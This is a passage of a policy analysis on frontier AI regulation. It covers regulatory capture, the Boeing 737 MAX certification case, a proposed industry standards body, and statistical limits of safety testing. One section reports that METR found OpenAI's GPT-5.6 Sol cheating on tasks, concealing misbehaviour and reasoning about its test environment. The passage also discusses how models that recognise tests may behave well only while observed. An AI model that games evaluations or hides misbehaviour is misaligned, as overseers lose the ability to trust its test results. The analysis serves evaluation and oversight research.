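Capture can happen under any of the regimes for frontier AI, but each is vulnerable in a different way. If officials can update a requirement quickly, they can also weaken it quickly when a company or a politician pressures them.

### What counts as capture

The classic account of regulatory capture is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by the economist George Stigler, which argues that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule moves $1 a year from each of 300 million people to three companies. Each company gains $100 million and can hire lobbyists to defend the rule, while hardly anyone will spend a day fighting over $1. Stigler expected industries to be especially keen on rules that keep out new competitors.

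Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and the historian David Moss think people allege capture too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), they ask for proof that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately caused the shift. A company's support for a rule doesn't prove this. They also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation. Weak capture is a reason to repair an agency rather than close it.

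An agency can favour big companies even if nobody has captured it. Carpenter argued in a 2004 paper on drug approval that established firms may get faster decisions because the regulator already knows their work. For the same reason, an AI authority might approve OpenAI's tenth model faster than a start-up's first.

The best-known study of capture in AI is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These opinions about how influence works don't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, because an expert can see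 a company lobbying without knowing what the government would have done otherwise.

### Five routes

An interested party can bend a regime in at least five ways.

- **Writing the standard.** A developer helps to draft a hacking test and recommends the kind of network on which its own model does worst.
- **Holding the information.** Policymakers who know little about a technology ask the people who know most, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that in AI these are often the dominant companies. A company can also submit too much. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls it "information capture" when firms gain control by burying an agency in material.
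- **Supplying the staff.** Reviewers may come from the companies they review or hope to work there next. The pool is small, because expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.
- **Paying the examiner.** In Gujarat, auditors reported far more truthfully once the plants they inspected no longer chose and paid them.
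- **Lobbying the decision-maker.** Jason and Susan Yackee studied more than 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them. They found in 2006 that comments from businesses influenced the final rules, while comments from others did not.

### Capture by politicians and by opponents of AI

Politicians can use these routes too, since power over releases lets them punish a company for its views or reward it for its loyalty. When the government suspended Fable 5 without publishing any criteria, outsiders could not rule out such a motive.

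The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could become another route. Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'* reports that under a policy the FTC proposed in July 2026, companies could face action for secretly steering a chatbot's answers towards ideological goals. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, linked the policy to President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. Stopping companies from lying about their products is ordinary FTC work, but an official who decides which answers are ideological could also press a company to change its politics. The FTC might also enforce the White House accord of September 2026. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests the agency could punish companies that break their public promises.

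Opponents of the industry can capture a regulator too. Ball lists teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and the media among the groups whose income AI threatens. A medical association might support broad limits on what a model can say about biology, partly because those limits would also keep the model from competing with doctors. If people who want AI development to stop took over the review of safety cases, they could reject every one and so impose a ban that no legislature had passed.

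### How Boeing certified the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification to a unit of Boeing employees, whom Boeing selected and paid. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had fewer than 50. By November 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to the unit, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

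FAA officials lacked information they needed about Boeing's MCAS software. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed, but in 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS activating by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Congressional investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the session, although some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about it.

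Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look minor. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, describing it as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA perceived undue pressure.

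The House transportation committee's 2020 report blamed Boeing for mistakes and secrecy and the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight. It also described cases where FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. A panel of international aviation authorities had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. But an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended delegation in January 2020 and doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have brought more rigorous scrutiny.

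The strongest evidence of capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, is that the experts were overruled. Boeing also kept information from the FAA, but that is better described as concealment, and even a perfectly independent official could have missed it. In December 2020, Congress addressed both problems by giving the FAA a say over which company employees could act on its behalf, prohibiting interference with their work, and requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

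Delegation, which Amodei favours for AI, could save an AI authority from hiring hundreds of specialists at once, but the authority would still need enough of them to notice when a company's employees had left something out. The American government's AI testing centre is poorly placed to do this. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

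### The charge that AI companies want a moat

In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

Ferguson made a similar charge in September 2026, after Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate on safety. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He warned that this could look like "moat digging", according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

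The economic argument is that compliance has fixed costs. If meeting a rule costs $20 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $40 billion, 1% for the invented developer with $2 billion, and 4% for a challenger that has just reached $500 million. Incumbents also have market positions to protect. A month before his warning, Ferguson had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

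Amodei answered Sacks that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Most start-ups will never come near that figure, so the law burdens Anthropic more than them. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, says technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. The companies can also cite what they have given up by being cautious. When the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI renewed their calls for stricter rules on 30 November, they mentioned their own pauses in testing and releases, according to Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*.

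The antitrust request is harder to defend. Several experts told reporters that existing law already allows companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. Anthropic may have wanted legal certainty. But Amodei also wanted companies to slow development together, and an agreement between rivals to hold back better products can harm customers even if the motive is safety. An exemption would be less suspicious if it covered sharing information about dangers and excluded prices, customers and release dates.

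AI companies have also spent heavily to prevent regulation. In August 2025 backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the political group Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. The industry has no single position for a captured government to adopt. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study also had more reason to fear weak regulation than Sacks's warning suggests.

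The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had pleased both Baptists, who objected to drinking, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally. Sincere and self-interested people can also support the same AI rule, so a legislator can't judge whether the rule is good from its supporters' motives. To prove the charge against Anthropic, Sacks would have to identify a provision that protects large companies without reducing catastrophic risk, and show that Anthropic got it adopted. SB 53's duties are unlikely to qualify because they are light.

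### A standards body run by the companies

The charge has more force against a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to run without government oversight. The idea began in July 2026 with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the funding.

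The idea gained wide support. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered an independent regulator with industry input. A draft executive order then stalled. The most detailed public account, 李's Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. If this account is right, two companies that disliked regulation helped remove the government from the plan.

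The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies hoped to launch a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李, it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their safety promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

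The companies have a reasonable case for going ahead. Congress has passed no frontier AI law, the government's testing centre is short of resources, and three developers will learn more if they share an incident format. A later law could adopt standards that have proved useful.

But SAFA would be open to capture by several of the five routes at once. Its founders would help write the standard and decide who may audit them, and they would probably pay for much of the work. The science advisers under discussion included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though the group had not approached everyone on its list. Both know the subject well, but METR might want certification from SAFA, and Christiano would advise on standards for a company that the foundation oversees.

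SAFA would also decide which models count as frontier models. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, but that SAFA's standards could apply to them later. Some in the industry fear that these developers would then have to meet standards they had little part in writing. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest too.

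FINRA's history shows why government supervision matters. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz used market data to study 100 heavily traded stocks on the Nasdaq exchange, where dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of the stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. FINRA's predecessor ran the exchange and was supposed to police the dealers. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to do so and made it spend $100 million more on enforcement. SAFA would have no government agency above it to compel such changes, and outsiders like Christie and Schultz can't see most of the data they would need to find problems.

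Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare industry funding to companies paying for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but never for defining what "safe" means. FINRA gives people from outside the industry a majority on its board, but the three warn that the board's priorities can still drift as those members' interests change. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) allows self-regulators a narrow role alongside public oversight.

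The White House accord has some of the same weaknesses. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the accord's six signatories would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Each company can choose its own auditor, which the Gujarat experiment suggests is a serious weakness. The Cato Institute considers this choice an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing.

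### The weakest point of each regime

Judged only by how hard they are to bend once they are in force, the regimes come out roughly as follows.

| Rank | Regime | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple prescriptive rules | The drafting, including exemptions |
| 2 | Compute thresholds | Where the number is set and what counts towards it |
| 3 | Independent examination | Who chooses and pays the examiner |
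| 4 | Capability thresholds in law | Who designs the test |
| 5 | Safety cases under a broad legal duty | The reviewer's skill and independence |
| 6 | Licensing | Officials' discretion |
| 7 | Company frameworks with disclosure | The company writes and interprets its own rules |

This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one for flexibility, because most of the features that let a regime adapt also make it easier for someone to turn it to their own ends. Independent examination does fairly well in both rankings, but it places third here only if someone other than the developer assigns and pays the examiner. If the developer assigns and pays the examiner, it belongs near the bottom.

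Simple rules resist capture best because even a friendly regulator can't easily excuse an obvious breach. Lobbyists therefore concentrate on the drafting, where a few words can create an exemption. The Kill Switch Act's exclusion for incidents during structured testing could help a developer more than years of lenient enforcement.

Under a compute threshold, the parties argue over the number. The hypothetical developer would prefer California's threshold, which doesn't cover its model. A competitor with a model above that threshold might prefer the lower European one, so that the law covered them both. Since no research has identified a dangerous amount of compute, each could hire an expert to support its figure. But once the law sets a number, officials can't quietly apply a different one to a favoured company.

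The designer of an evaluation has more room to influence the result, because small choices can decide it. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test network on each independent attempt. It will fail to break in, and so look safe, in 95% of tests that allow one attempt but only 36% of tests that allow 20. A developer could therefore make a pass much more likely by persuading the regulator to allow only one attempt, even if the threshold stays the same.

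A safety case can overwhelm a weak reviewer. If a developer submits 5,000 pages, four reviewers who divide them up and each read 50 pages a day need 25 working days to read everything once. A 30-day review window has only about 21 working days, so the reviewers would have to rely on the developer's summary. In the Nimrod case, an independent adviser failed to correct this kind of reliance. It would help to limit the page count, let reviewers demand new tests, and add a second review by people who have not met the developer.

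Licensing ranks below safety cases here because an official can use it to harm a company as well as to favour one. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would reduce that risk. A licence that depended on a properly reviewed safety case would resist capture about as well as the safety case itself. If reviewers could refuse safety cases without giving reasons, those safety cases would be no better than the licences of June 2026.

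### Facts that would show capture

Most of these regimes are too new for anyone to prove that they have been captured, but several developments would be evidence of capture.

- The final text of a rule matches a company's draft on a point that independent experts opposed, and the agency gives no reason. In the case of the Kill Switch Act, a critic would need evidence that a developer had asked for the testing exclusion.
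- Managers repeatedly overrule their technical staff after a company complains, as the House committee found at the FAA. A few such cases may be honest disagreements, so it matters whether the managers ever overrule staff in the other direction.
- Examiners chosen by developers approve models that randomly assigned examiners reject. If hidden checks suggest that 15% of submissions have serious faults, an honest and competent examiner would pass 20 in a row only about 4% of the time.
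- Companies replace strict auditors more often than lenient ones, or reviewers who approve models get jobs with developers more often than those who refuse.
- Two developers submit similar evidence and get different decisions, and the difference follows their political relations with the government. This would be evidence of capture by politicians.
- A reviewer rejects every case and can't describe any evidence that would change the decision. This could mean that opponents of AI have taken over the review, though it could also mean that every case was bad.

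Outsiders can check these facts only if authorities publish their drafts, reasons and staff dissents, and keep a record of who examined each model and who paid the examiners. Authorities can publish almost all of this while withholding a model's dangerous details.

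## How strong the evidence is under each regime

Even an honest examiner with full access to a developer can't conclude more than the evidence supports. The hypothetical developer's best result is that 300 attempts to misuse its model all failed. The strength of that evidence depends partly on simple statistics and partly on who made the attempts.

### What 300 failed attempts establish

Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of getting past the safeguards, and no attempt affects another. The probability that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't reject comes from this equation:

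(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This "rule of three" is accurate enough when n is above 30. Drug-safety specialists use it when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

For 300 attempts with no successes, the upper bound is 1%, which is also the limit in the developer's framework, so the developer made just enough attempts to show that it met the limit. If one attempt had succeeded, the observed rate would have been about 0.3%, still well under the limit, but the upper bound would have risen to about 1.6%. The framework doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the observed rate or the upper bound, so the developer could have released the model anyway.

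| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes this allows in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

In the earlier risk estimate, the developer could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year if only 1 in 500 misuse attempts got through. It would need 1,500 failed attempts in a row to support that 1 in 500 rate, five times as many as it has.

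The true rate could be well below the upper bound, or even zero, but a developer has to run more tests or find another kind of evidence to claim a lower rate.

The result without safeguards is even less precise. The model completed 3 of 10 simulated attacks, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If an authority refused models with a true rate above 10%, it couldn't tell from these ten runs whether this model was over the limit.

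### Attackers who learn from each other

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what attackers will do. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that tests can predict the reliability of ordinary software only if they are statistically representative of how people will use it, and that a program that rarely fails for one customer may fail often for another.

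Testers often repeat themselves. Suppose the 300 attempts consisted of 30 ideas tried 10 times each, and an idea that failed once would always fail. The developer would then have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound would be about 10% instead of 1%.

Real attackers also look for the weakest point and share what they find. If 200 groups each have a 1% chance of discovering a method that works, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Once that group publishes its method, everyone else's success rate could jump overnight. A developer can respond by repairing the safeguard and closing accounts, but safety then depends on how quickly the developer notices, which the 300 attempts didn't test.

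When a drug study finds no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. A reviewer of the invented model's test results would likewise ask whether the testers could recognise a partial success, how many people took part and how long they had.

### The limits of reliability testing

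Even perfectly representative tests can't establish the very low failure rates that some industries demand. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a system that is allowed only a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure would give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

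Engineers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years because the frequent faults appear first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

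They also calculated what a period without failures should lead someone to expect. If an observer starts with no other information and sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 1 in 11 chance of another 10,000. If an AI company's staff have used a model for a year without a serious incident, and public release then increases its use a hundredfold, the formula gives only a 1% chance of another year without one. The company has other information, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows how little a clean record adds to that information when use is about to grow so much.

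Evidence may also include the company's record with earlier products. If a method has worked n times out of n, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will work next time. After ten safe models, the probability that the eleventh is safe would be about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini consider even that optimistic, because the next product may differ from its predecessors in some important way. They found that combining a good record with a long clean test helps, but not dramatically.

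Cheaper computing has since made very large numbers of tests possible. Butler and Finelli had already noted that their result has an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use and can be tested much faster than they are used. An AI developer can similarly run millions of automated attacks. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, explain that with so many tests, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the method of judging each answer can be trusted. Three million automated attacks of the same kind would satisfy the last row of the table above, but they would provide little evidence about how the system would respond to a person trying a new kind of attack.

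They also argue that no single limit on testing applies to all software. The claims anyone can make depend on the system and the available evidence, and the limit moves as methods improve. Where the evidence falls short, a government can openly accept more risk as a political decision, or keep the system out of use.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing gives bounds too weak for aircraft software, and asks whether the software itself has to be that reliable. For frontier AI, a less reliable model could be acceptable if a monitor or a human stops its failures before they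 cause harm, but the developer would then need evidence that the monitor or human can do so.

### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

Another problem with AI tests is that testers may not agree on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

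The model often cheated, either by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using approaches that the task prohibited. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
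| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and each way of treating cheating has a drawback. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. If it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with an ability it may not have. Leaving out the affected attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval equals more than five years of full-time work.

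METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, relying on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That was reasonable, but it means the independent test contributed less to the conclusion than a reader might assume.

OpenAI had to approve METR's post about its evaluation, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says the review was meant to protect secrets and didn't change its conclusions or tone, but it also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

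### Clean results from models that recognise tests

METR also saw Sol reason extensively about the evaluation environment. If a model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so its test results may overstate how well it normally behaves.

Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will attack other systems in real use, and expects such a model to misbehave in half of the tests it doesn't recognise. If it would recognise none of the tests, twenty clean results reduce the 10% to almost zero. But if there is a 90% chance that it would recognise the whole set and behave well throughout, the same results reduce the 10% only to about 9%, and another thousand tests of the same kind would hardly lower it further.

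An improvement in a model's behaviour can be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol cheating and trying to conceal misbehaviour, because a company that finds such obvious problems would probably find worse ones. If future models show far fewer problems, METR might become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. METR believes a traditional test before release can't settle whether they have, and that examiners would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

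Examiners can look for evidence that would distinguish an honest model from one that is careful to hide misbehaviour. They can compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use, read its reasoning where possible, and check whether the developer trained it in ways that would reward hiding that reasoning. This gives them a reply to critics who might object that every result looks bad if misbehaviour is alarming and good behaviour is suspicious.

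Tests of ability have a different weakness, incomplete elicitation. Completing an attack proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with other testers, better tools or more time. To help METR elicit Sol's abilities, OpenAI provided a version without the usual restrictions, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up its coding software. A regulator with only an ordinary customer's access would get weaker evidence from the same tasks, and the lower scores would make the model look safer.

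### The laboratory trial

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring what people achieve with a model instead of how the model scores on its own. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants worked on tasks that together resembled the work needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

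The trial took place in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. Participants in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The trial therefore found no evidence that AI helped novices complete the whole sequence, but it didn't rule out a substantial effect.

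Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

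The low completion rates were the main problem. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the rates they found, a trial would need about 630 people to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, their time would cost about $570,000, not including the laboratory, supplies and staff. A trial four times as large would cost well over $2 million in wages, and developers would still have replaced the tested models by the time the results were available.

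This is still some of the most direct evidence available about misuse. Models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests, and a regulator who saw only those scores would probably have expected a much larger effect. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a novice what to do with their hands.

But Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as the worst case. Two fifths of the AI group never gave a model a picture to analyse, and people with more practice might have got more help. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. A trial of novices can't show how much AI helps a trained biologist. The result is some evidence about Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which concerns people with basic training, and almost none about CB-2.

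### What each regime's evidence supports

The regimes require very different things from a developer. The table below ranks them roughly from strongest to weakest by how well they support the conclusion that a model's risk is acceptable. The ranking assumes people carry out each regime competently.

| Rank | Regime | What someone observes | What follows from it | What would defeat the inference |
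|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety cases under a broad legal duty | Tests, records and expert judgements, with an argument that connects them to a limit on risk | The risk is probably acceptable in the stated setting, if every necessary claim holds | A missing danger, a false claim, or a reviewer who accepts weak support |
| 2 | Independent examination | Internal records, staff and models that the public can't see | The developer's account is accurate as far as the examiner could check | Limited access, or a question too narrow to reveal the danger |
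| 3 | Licensing | Results on tests that the authority chose before release | The model met the authority's standard | A standard unrelated to catastrophe, or no standard at all |
| 4 | Capability thresholds | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | The model has at least the ability it showed | Poor elicitation, a model that recognises tests, or tasks unlike real attacks |
| 5 | Company frameworks with disclosure | The company's policy and a summary of its results | The company has made certain promises and claims | Vague promises, selective reporting, or a change of policy |
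| 6 | Prescriptive rules | A log, a date or a timed shutdown | The developer took the required measure | A danger that the measure doesn't affect |
| 7 | Compute thresholds | The number of operations used in training | The model is large enough to deserve a closer look | Efficient methods that make smaller models equally dangerous |

Safety cases rank first because they are the only regime here that always requires someone to argue that the system is safe. Licensing could require this too if the licence depended on a safety case, but an authority can also grant a licence for passing an irrelevant test. The June 2026 export letters would rank last, since nobody outside the government knew what evidence would have satisfied it.

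Independent examination ranks above licensing because an examiner who sees the original records can catch a developer that has left out bad results. A regulator who grants a licence based only on summaries would miss the omission. An Illinois audit would rank lower than this row suggests, because the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework.

Prescriptive rules rank low even though they produce the most certain observations. An inspector can be almost sure that a shutdown took 50 seconds, but that fact supports only a small part of the claim that a model is safe. Many such rules also rest on the broader hope that good practice produces safe systems, and there is little evidence that it does. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that engineers who used IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what following its recommended practices showed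 about a system's reliability.

### Doubt about the argument itself

A safety case explains why the observations matter but doesn't add new ones. The 300 failed attempts support an upper bound of 1 in 100 whether the developer records them in a spreadsheet or a claim tree. Buhl and colleagues expect the explanation to make gaps in the evidence easier to see.

Writing the argument down can and should reduce a developer's confidence, because it shows how doubts about separate claims add up, which a list of encouraging test results would not. The case for the invented model needed four claims, plus a fifth about how the model itself behaves. If the developer were 95% sure of each and the doubts were independent, it could be only 77% sure that all five were true.

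Doubt about the argument can also matter more than the risk the argument calculates. Suppose a safety case puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. Reviewers are 95% sure that its reasoning is sound, but think the probability could be 1 in 100 if it isn't. Their overall estimate should be:

0.95 × 1/100,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 ≈ 1/2,000

Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. To meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, the reviewers would have to be more than 99% sure of the reasoning, and nobody has shown that AI reviewers can be that reliable. Older industries struggle with this too. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses used to justify the very low accident probabilities that regulators require often turn out to be wrong, even when nobody acted in bad faith.

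This is a reason to distrust very small numbers in a safety case, but the other regimes have the same problem. A developer whose model passes a fixed test also relies on the argument that a model that passes is safe enough, but it doesn't have to write that argument down or say how confident it is.

A safety case could still lead to new evidence if the developer started it during design, as Feakins and colleagues recommend. A developer that began with the claim tree would have run shutdown drills and studied model theft while there was still time to redesign the model. The evidence would come from the drills, and the safety case would have contributed only if the developer wouldn't have run them otherwise. Nobody has measured how often safety cases lead AI companies to run tests they would otherwise have skipped.

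### Studies that could settle it

Researchers can test whether safety cases help people find faults without waiting for enough catastrophes to compare regimes. They could give all reviewers the same test results for a model with a known hidden fault, then give half of them a safety case based on those results and the other half a checklist. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other found the fault, about 190 independent reviews would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 80 hours a review, that would take about 15,000 hours, less than the participants spent in the biology trial, though qualified reviewers are scarcer than novices.

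The study should include some models without serious faults, so that reviewers can't do well by rejecting everything. If reviewers given the safety case approved more faulty models than reviewers without it, that would directly support Leveson's concern about confirmation bias. If they found more faults and rejected no more of the sound models, the evidence for safety cases would be stronger than it is now.

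A second study could test the effect on developers. Researchers would randomly assign teams with similar models either to write a safety case from the start or to prepare an ordinary risk report before release. Outside testers who didn't know which method a team had used would look for remaining weaknesses. This would address Feakins and colleagues' point more directly, but few companies have enough comparable projects, and fewer would agree to random assignment.

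Developers could begin a third kind of study immediately by recording how confident they are in each claim and checking later whether it held. For example, they could predict how often customers will get past a safeguard, since this happens often enough to measure. If their confidence is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the claims they made with 90% confidence should hold. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose a similar experiment for conventional software. It would test a theory that uses assessors' confidence that a program has no faults to predict, conservatively, how long the program will run without failing.

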